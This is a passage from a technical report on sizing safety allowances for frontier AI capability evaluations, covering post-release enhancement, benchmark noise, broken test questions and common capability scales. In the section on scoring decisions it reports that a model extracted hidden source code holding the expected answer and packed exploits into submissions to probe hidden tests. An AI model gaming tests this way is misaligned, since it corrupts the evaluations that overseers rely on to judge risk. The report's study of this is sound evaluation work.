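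None of these studies measured the shortfall for biological or chemical weapons, which some of the most important thresholds cover. HealthBench is the closest, but it tests clinical advice, and its gains ranged from almost zero to 28 points depending on how the researchers used the tokens. A developer that needs an allowance for biology today would have to rely on expert judgement or run its own tests with rising budgets and several scaffolds.

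## Sizing the allowance for post-release enhancement

People can make a released model more capable without training a new one. They can connect it to a web browser or a debugger, find a better prompt, write a scaffold that breaks long jobs into steps, or have it answer a question a hundred times and keep the best answer. They can also fine-tune it lightly on examples of the target task. The allowance for post-release enhancement covers only techniques that people invent, or can first afford, after the test date, since earlier ones belong to the elicitation shortfall. Developers can't test these later techniques in advance, so they have to size the allowance from the gains that earlier models showed after they were tested.

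### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to measure such gains appeared in December 2023, when GPT-4 was less than a year old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for more than a dozen techniques. The results were hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a quiz. They therefore converted each result into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

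1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement. The training should be optimal, so that no smaller amount of compute would reach *p*.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained optimally with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

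A result of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training compute, or 2.3 doublings.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The one-time fine-tuning needed for a model to use them typically took under 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes under 0.01%. A single fivefold enhancement after testing would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer.

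One of the techniques came from a team working on maths word problems. They had a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters attempt 7,500 problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to judge how likely each attempt was to be correct. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute. In the test, the small model wrote 100 answers to each problem and the verifier chose which one to submit. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters that the team had only fine-tuned to give correct answers. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique was worth more than a 26x increase in training compute, or 4.7 doublings. Each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce, which would matter to a company serving millions of people but much less to an attacker with one problem to solve.

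### Why the 2023 figures are unreliable

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some gains looked large because the comparison was weak. For example, a coding model that practised on problems it had written itself showed a gain above 22, but the baseline model had no fine-tuning for coding. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, had a gain of about 9 on some tests of Google's PaLM models, but the largest PaLM model had received too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. More recent models showed smaller gains.

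Benchmarks where extra compute barely raises scores distort the figures even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from an improved kind of verifier by comparing the 8 points it added with the 20 points added by about 200 times more compute, which gives 200^(8/20), or about 8x. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same verifier's gain would have been about 69x. On a hard maths benchmark, this kind of calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, where the model submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high.

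Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report, and the inventors of a technique have reason to pick ones where it does well, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use several tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and maths questions but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

A developer also cannot multiply the gains of separate techniques. A 26x gain from a verifier and a 9x gain from chain-of-thought prompting would multiply to 234x, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that real combinations gain much less. They had too little data to check, because few papers reported the techniques both separately and together. The paper on AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems, came close. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it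 solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the score slightly, and the combined gain was about 6x.

### Inference, systems and restricted assets

Many of the techniques from 2023 are now standard, so a developer that tests its models competently has already counted them. The allowance for a 2026 model needs to cover what can still be added. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, that progress increasingly depends on "non-model gains", which need no advance in the underlying model. They offer no new measurements, but their three categories help in sizing an allowance because some are much easier to forecast than others.

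Inference gain comes from spending more compute when the model answers. Goemans and colleagues consider it the most promising kind of gain to forecast, because researchers are finding regular scaling laws for it. If the cost of running a model fell tenfold after release, an attacker with a fixed budget could buy ten times as many tokens. If the trend in AISI's cyber tests held, that would add about 2.2 doublings of time horizon without any new technique.

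Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, prompting and narrow fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues find this gain harder to extrapolate because a clever scaffold may appear at any time, and anyone can copy it once the method is public. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

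Asset gain comes from restricted resources such as classified data or government expertise. A developer without access to these can't measure what they would add. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for a gain from specialised data equivalent to 1,000 times more compute, but Davidson and colleagues themselves doubted figures that large. A developer worried about criminals could reasonably leave this category out, but one worried about governments would need a government's help to estimate it.

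One objection is that the base model still sets the limit, since many of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that base models remain important, but reply that non-model gains let more people do something dangerous, even if the most capable systems stay at the frontier.

### Testing the same model again

The most direct evidence would come from retesting a released model every few months with the newest tools. Few researchers have done exactly this, but several studies come close, and their results differ widely.

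The smallest gains come from evaluators who started with a competent setup. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its scaffolds. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% for the raw model to 30% for the June 2023 version. METR then gave that version a series of better scaffolds, which roughly retraced a year of METR's own progress, and the success rate rose to 38%. That 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

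Those 8 points are equivalent to roughly one doubling of training compute. METR found that OpenAI's post-training, worth about 26 points, helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about two doublings.

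In February, METR (2026) ran a similar check on newer models. It tested Claude Code and Codex, which are scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models and so might beat METR's general-purpose ones. GPT-5 had been out for about six months, and METR used newer versions of both scaffolds than in its earlier tests. Neither gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Claude Code fourfold barely changed the result. However, companies design these scaffolds mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without human input.

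Gains are larger when the starting point is weak. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models improve notably when they use their own companies' scaffolds instead of a deliberately minimal one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, started with an existing hacking scaffold and an open model with 32 billion parameters. This setup solved 58% of a set of hacking tasks from a high-school competition in one attempt. They then tried repeated attempts, longer attempts, rewritten prompts, redesigned workflows and fine-tuning on the model's own successes. Eight hours on one high-end chip, costing under $36, raised the success rate above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best. If a developer had reported the 58%, most of this gain would count as elicitation shortfall,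 because all the methods already existed.

The largest apparent gain over time is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three entries from different dates that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same company's scaffold (*Coding Agents Have Converged*). These entries solved 198, 277 and 314 problems, a spread of 23 percentage points. Four other pairings with repeat entries varied by only 3 to 8 points.

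A developer should be wary of using the 23 points. Liu and colleagues don't give the dates, so the scores don't show how fast the results moved. They also had to standardise inconsistent model names by hand, and two entries under one name may have used different versions of the model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) points out that teams don't have to disclose how they obtained their results, so outsiders often can't tell what changed.

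### Do old gains predict new ones?

Sizing an allowance from earlier models assumes that later models gain about as much from enhancement. Some evidence suggests they gain less. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate prompting method added 9 points for GPT-4o on a 100-problem sample and nothing for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues found that one scaffold solved 95 more problems than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4.

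The pattern depends on the unit, though. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger AI models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The average score of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 49% to 75%, and that of the more capable Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76% to 87%. The more capable model gained less than half as many points, but the scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's failures, 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT. Gains in points do shrink as scores approach 100%, but a developer could be wrong to conclude from this that scaffolds matter less for more capable models.

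This experiment also suggests that old models may improve faster in future. If new models can write good scaffolds for their predecessors, each release by another developer could make a model already in use more capable.

### Reading the allowance from a curve

To turn retests into an allowance, a developer needs a model that has been available for some time and a fixed set of tasks. Let *B*(*m*) be the best score that anyone has obtained from that model by *m* months after release, and let *H* be the number of months for which the developer will be exposed. The allowance is

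$$P = B(H) - B(0)$$

For illustration, suppose retests of an earlier model gave these scores:

| Months since release | Best score so far | Gain since release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 55% | 5 points |
| 6 | 59% | 9 points |
| 12 | 64% | 14 points |
| 24 | 68% | 18 points |

A developer exposed for three months would allow 5 points, and one exposed for two years would allow 18.

The starting score *B*(0) should be the best that anyone could get at release with the tools then available, which may be higher than the developer's own test result. Otherwise the curve also includes the elicitation shortfall. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer that prepares its models for testing with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem". That helps establish *B*(0), but the later gain still has to be estimated.

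The tasks have to stay the same too. GPT-5's time horizon rose when METR changed its task set, although nobody had improved the model. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, because developers can tune scaffolds to a public benchmark, and measured performance then rises faster than real ability.

Random error also pushes the curve upwards. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. The developer can correct this by rerunning the top-scoring scaffold and using the second score.

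Neglect has the opposite effect. People who build scaffolds tend to move on to newer models, so an old model's curve may flatten because nobody is still working on that model. A developer that pays for its own retests can avoid this and can also test whether the newest scaffolds work on models the public has abandoned.

A developer needs curves for several earlier models, since the next model may gain more than the last. If it has curves for five and sets the allowance at the largest gain among them, a sixth model drawn from the same pattern would have a one-in-six chance of gaining more than the allowance. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take curves for nineteen earlier models.

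### Hosted models and released weights

For the same curve, the allowance depends heavily on how people access the model. A developer that serves its model through an interface can still act on a new technique, so its exposure is only the time between retests plus its response time. With a retest every two months and a month to respond, *H* is three months, and the allowance in the example is 5 points. Each retest that finds a higher score also moves the model closer to the threshold, so the developer may eventually have to add safeguards even if every gain stays within its allowance.

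This exposure stays short only if the developer finds out about new techniques, and attackers have no reason to publish theirs where developers will see them. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 for its own use. Davidson and colleagues suggested analysing the interface's inputs and outputs, which could reveal private techniques as well as public ones.

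With public weights, the exposure lasts as long as people keep using the model, and the allowance in the example is 18 points over two years. The curve may also be steeper, because people with the weights can do things that an interface prevents. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and expected that full access might give substantially better results. Wei and colleagues, who had their model's weights, improved its score on new tasks by fine-tuning it on just 33 of its own successful attempts.

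Such improvements can outlast the tools they were made for. *DCAS* (2026) describes a coding model fine-tuned to plan its work in one scaffold. The gain persisted in a newer release of that scaffold, and the model improved by 3.4 and 7.0 points in two scaffolds it had not been trained on. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model today may therefore be able to combine the gain with next year's scaffold.

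A developer that releases weights should draw its curve from earlier models whose weights were also public. If it has curves only for hosted models, it should treat them as a minimum. Stolen weights are exposed to enhancement for as long as public ones, so even a company that never publishes its models needs the larger allowance for any threshold where theft is part of the threat.

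## Sizing the allowance for benchmark noise

A developer can size this allowance on the day it tests a model, because the scatter in the results shows how large the random error is. The allowance covers only random error, which would change if evaluators repeated the test with new tasks and runs. It doesn't cover systematic error, which pushes the score the same way every time. For example, if a marking program rejects some correct answers, the score will be too low in every run, and a larger sample will make evaluators more confident in that score without correcting it.

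### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model attempts *n* unrelated tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model passes 30 of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. A developer willing to accept a one-in-twenty risk of underestimating the model multiplies this by 1.645 and allows 10.6 points, treating the 50% score as though it could be 61%.

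Running each task several times helps less than one might expect. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If it passes those mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of the variance comes from the choice of tasks and only one third from luck in the runs. With *K* runs per task, the standard error is

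$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{task}^2 + \sigma_{run}^2/K}{n}}$$

Here the two variances are 0.167 and 0.083. For 60 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points with one run per task, 5.5 with six, and 5.3 with unlimited runs.

Developers therefore need to state whether their error bars describe a rerun of the same tasks or a test on new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A safety buffer needs the second kind, because the concern is what a model can do beyond the test tasks. In its January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST also asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and to qualify the claims they base on a score.

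The first formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but benchmark designers often write several variants of one problem. A model that solves one variant will probably solve the others. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each family of tasks before squaring them:

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - p)\Big)^2}$$

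Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model passes task *i* and 0 if it fails, and *c* runs over the families. Suppose the 60 tasks form 20 families of three. The model passes all three tasks in five families, two in another five, one in another five and none in the last five. It still scores 50%, but the clustered standard error is 8.3 points instead of 6.5, the same as for 36 unrelated tasks, so the allowance rises from 10.6 points to 13.7.

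Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's suite as having 228 tasks in 79 families. Six runs of each task give 1,368 results. A developer that treated these as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for a model that passes half. If the results within a family were always identical, there would be only 79 independent results, and the standard error would be about 5.6 percentage points.

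### METR's intervals

To turn pass rates into a time horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then resamples its data by drawing families at random, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

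METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The top of the interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval of a normal distribution spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.54 doublings and a one-in-twenty allowance is 0.9 doublings. The table applies the same arithmetic to three other models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

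| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Standard deviation | One-in-twenty allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 0.95 | 1.6 |

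The interval widens for stronger models because METR has few tasks hard enough that they fail, and evaluators need such failures to set an upper bound on a model's ability. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. At the time, none of METR's tasks took a person more than 30 hours.

METR's original suite was already short of tasks. It had only 14 in the one-to-four-hour range that leading models occupied in 2025, according to the critique *how to game the metr plot*. METR's January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. On the original suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, or 3.5 doublings, which would have required an allowance of 1.5 doublings. The revision cut the allowance to 0.9. At a four-month doubling time, the 0.6 doublings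 saved equal about ten weeks of growth.

For a model near the limit of what the suite can measure, the normal approximation makes the allowance too small. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate and 1.3 below it. A developer should take the 95th percentile directly from the resampled results rather than multiply a standard deviation by 1.645.

The full interval is the right one for judging how far a model is from a threshold, but it exaggerates the noise in a comparison between two models tested on the same tasks, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both models' scores. METR ran five models through the same tasks on two software systems, and a model's horizon differed between the systems by 0.3 doublings on average, far less than the intervals would suggest. Not all of this difference was noise, since two of the models did significantly better on the older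 system.

### Errors outside the interval

METR's resampling holds the human completion times fixed, although they are noisy too. METR usually sets a task's human time to the geometric mean of several people's successful attempts. When it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian count as the case for 29% of tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

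METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Measured in doublings, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for one attempt and 1.5 for an estimate. Averaging four attempts reduces the 1.1 to about 0.55.

This random error also biases the horizon estimates. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated than underestimated, so METR probably overestimates the strongest models' horizons. One correction method reduced the frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. That bias makes a buffer more cautious, but the same noise probably makes the 80% horizon about 20% too short, so a threshold defined at 80% success would need extra room.

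The people METR timed may also be unrepresentative. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because the people it hired had less context than someone doing the same work as part of their job. If so, the error affects every task and does not average out.

Fitting the curve introduces another error. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves by mistake, which made all the curves too shallow. The correction of up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, is smaller than the sampling error for Opus 4.5. But resampling could not have revealed the mistake, because every resample used the same faulty calculation.

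The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved its 50% point toward longer tasks. Other reasonable curves shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% (0.6 doublings) and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these alternatives stay within the published intervals, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

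Decisions about scoring can matter far more, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
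| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that interval covers almost ten doublings. Both alternative estimates lie above the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a noise allowance based on that interval would not have covered the difference. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

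A developer should choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, and the rule should depend on the threshold. For a research threshold, it is defensible to count breaking into the test environment as a failure, because the break-in is no evidence that the model can do a long research task honestly. For a hacking threshold, the same exploit may be a sign of the ability evaluators are looking for.

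### Broken test questions

If a grader rejects a share *f* of correct answers and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones, a model with a true pass rate of *p* will score *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*. If *f* is 10% and *g* is 2%, a score of 50% corresponds to a true pass rate of about 55%. Evaluators can estimate *f* and *g* by having people re-grade a sample of answers, then correct the score.

This correction works less well when the errors are concentrated in a few broken questions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score at most 84% however many times it was run, and a model that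 scored 60% would really be solving 71%.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores the other way. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether a given model's score is too high or too low.

FrontierMath, the set of advanced maths problems, had a similar fault. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. METR also had to repair its suite in January, removing 15 tasks and changing the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit.

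A developer should fix such questions rather than add an allowance for them. Until it has audited the whole test, it can use the flaw rate in a random sample to estimate how far the score might be off. OpenAI's 59.4% flaw rate would be a poor estimate for the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, and those are the most likely to have broken tests.

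### Checking the allowance

Noise is the easiest of the four allowances to calibrate because evaluators can repeat the measurement. Growth and post-release enhancement depend on events after the test, and the elicitation shortfall depends on a maximum that nobody observes. To check the noise estimate, a developer can split its task families into two random halves and compare the scores. In the example with 60 tasks and a clustered standard error of 8.3 points, the halves should typically differ by about 17 points. If they regularly differ by much more, the stated error is too small.

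Adding independent task families also shrinks the allowance, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many. It is hard to find tasks long enough for the newest models and people willing to spend days on them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should put firmer upper limits on strong models, but if their lengths are estimated rather than measured, they also bring in the larger error of 1.5 doublings each.

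### Whether the test tracks the dangerous ability

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. METR's update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

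In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These gaps are more than five doublings, several times the noise allowance for any model in the table of METR's intervals. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because a specialist may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures himself, and he compares them with an extrapolation from the capabilities index, not with METR's measurements of the same models.

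An overstated score is the safer mistake for a capability buffer, since it sets off the alarm early. But benchmarks could understate dangerous abilities. They usually test a model working alone, while a criminal with some expertise can supply the judgement the model lacks, choose which of its suggestions to follow and correct its mistakes. Together they might succeed at a task the model always fails by itself. To measure that, evaluators would have to compare people using the model with a group working without it, as in the slow laboratory trials for biology. Adding tasks and runs to the original benchmark would only narrow the interval around the score the model gets by itself.

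## Whether the four allowances can share one unit

On the evidence available, a developer might allow 2.8 doublings of time horizon for six months of growth, 12 points on a maths benchmark for elicitation shortfall, a fivefold compute-equivalent gain for post-release enhancement, and 10.6 points on a different test for noise. These figures are in different units, so the developer has to convert them to one scale before it can add them up and check whether the total fits within the gap between the model and the threshold. Every candidate scale depends on an assumption that sometimes fails.

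| Scale | What the conversion assumes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Any gain is worth some amount of extra training compute | The exchange rate differs between model families and between tasks |
| Calendar months of progress | Capability keeps growing at a known pace | The pace changes, or one developer runs ahead of the trend |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take people longer are harder for models | The link is weak in some domains, and very long tasks are scarce |
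| Composite index | One number describes a model's ability across many benchmarks | Models specialise, and few general benchmarks test dangerous skills |
| Latent ability | One underlying skill explains which questions a model passes | Several skills are involved, and too few models exist to fit the scale well |

The trouble with effective compute is clearest for enhancements that, like Toolformer, help with only some tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would, but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. The same enhancement therefore equals almost 12 doublings of training compute or none, depending on the test.

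Time horizon has a similar weakness. METR found that the length of a video barely predicts whether a model can answer questions about it, and that the price of a freelance programming job does not predict whether OpenAI's o1 can do it. A horizon measured in video length or job price would be meaningless.

### Converting a fourfold gain in compute

To convert the fourfold gain that set Anthropic's testing interval into time horizon, a developer can go through the calendar. Let *R* be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, *d* the number of months in which the time horizon doubles, and *K* the gain to convert:

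$$\text{doublings of time horizon} = \frac{12}{d}\cdot\frac{\log K}{\log R}$$

If *R* grows 9x a year, Anthropic's illustrative rate, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles about 1.9 times in that period.

The formula converts compute to time horizon through calendar time, because both have grown with time. The conversion fails when either trend changes. If AI research speeds up and effective compute starts to grow 81x a year, a fourfold gain will take 3.8 months. A developer that updates this rate but keeps the old four-month doubling time for the horizon will convert the gain to 0.9 doublings, halving its allowance just as progress accelerates. If horizon growth has sped up equally, the correct figure is still 1.9 doublings.

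The developer may also take a while to notice the change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method could detect it in two to three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Ho and colleagues also provide a conversion that doesn't depend on calendar time. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and estimated how much capability rises with training compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe. They then related the same scale to METR's time horizons. Multiplying the two slopes gives about 0.62 doublings of time horizon per doubling of compute, so a fourfold gain in compute corresponds to about 1.2 doublings of time horizon.

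Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a third estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizon grows roughly as the 0.454 power of training compute. They inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they urge caution about applying the result to other models.

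| Route | 4x effective compute | Anthropic's old 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Through the calendar (9x a year, four-month doubling) | 1.9 doublings | 2.4 doublings |
| Through Ho and colleagues' capability scale | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5 across Llama families) | 1.6 |
| Through Whitfill and colleagues' power law | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The highest result is twice the lowest, but by every method the sixfold buffer is smaller than the 2.8 doublings a developer might need for six months of growth alone.

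If the power law is right, effective compute would have to grow about 98x a year for the horizon to double every four months, or about 29x on Ho and colleagues' figures. The disagreement arises either because 9x is too low or because small open models gain less from extra compute than frontier models do. It is plausible that 9x is too low, since Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone increase effective compute about 6x a year, twice the figure in Anthropic's illustration. But their estimates range from 1x to 50x.

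Test scores need a different conversion because a percentage point does not always represent the same change in capability. On METR's software tasks, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. For a test whose tasks are all about the same length, this makes a rise from 50% to 60% equal to 0.7 doublings of time horizon, and a rise from 80% to 90% equal to 1.4. The 10.6-point noise allowance for a score of 50% converts to about 0.7 doublings. A developer that converted points at a flat rate would make its allowances too small for strong models.

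### Item response theory

Designers of human exams faced the same problem of comparing scores from different tests, and many of them use item response theory to solve it. The theory gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*, on one line. It also gives each question a discrimination, *a*, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

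A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes it half the time. A model one unit stronger passes 88% of the time if the question's discrimination is 2, but only 62% if it is 0.5. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which questions. Ability is called latent because nobody observes it directly.

In principle, this scale could hold all four allowances. Evaluators could enter the same model twice, once with their usual prompts and once with their best ones, and treat the difference in ability as elicitation shortfall. Retesting the model a year later with new tools would measure post-release enhancement, and testing the next model would measure growth. The fit provides a standard error for noise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that ability estimates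 stay comparable when different models answer different subsets of the questions, so the tests need not be identical.

One study fitted such scales to eight benchmarks and 192 models. Roughly ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score on several of the benchmarks, which would greatly reduce the work of frequent retesting. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully, not whether they have dangerous capabilities, so this reduction may not carry over to long tasks.

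Their results also show two weaknesses. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and it took three to explain 77%. The sample of 192 models was also small compared with human exams, which have thousands of test-takers. When the team fitted half of the models without extra statistical constraints, the 25 most discriminating questions in one benchmark kept 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. With constraints, they kept 68%.

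The choice of scale can change the answer too. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that two models with the same percentage score can get different ability estimates if they fail different questions. The method also assumes that, for a model of given ability, passing one question doesn't change the chance of passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks, and families of near-identical tasks are an obvious case.

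Composite indexes work much the same way, but usually start from whole-benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on Ho and colleagues' method and has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, though individual models can deviate from that rate. Ho and colleagues' formula gives o3 a horizon of 108 minutes, close to what METR measured, but gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 minutes against a measured 56, an error of 0.6 doublings.

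A developer also has to place the capability threshold on whichever latent scale it uses. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and the data provide little evidence of where success begins. A threshold that no model has reached has the same problem. If the fit places the threshold too high, the buffer will look larger than it is.

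### Why a saturated test has no scale

On a test of 60 tasks of similar length, METR's average slope implies that going from 30 passes to 31 is a gain of about 0.1 doublings of time horizon, while going from 58 to 59 is a gain of 1.2. If a model passes all 60, the results put no upper limit on its ability, so evaluators can't calculate a shortfall, an enhancement or a noise allowance from them.

Item response theory leads to the same conclusion. The information that a question provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which peaks when the model passes half the time. At a 98% pass rate it is about one-thirteenth of that peak, so evaluators would need about 13 times as many questions for the same precision.

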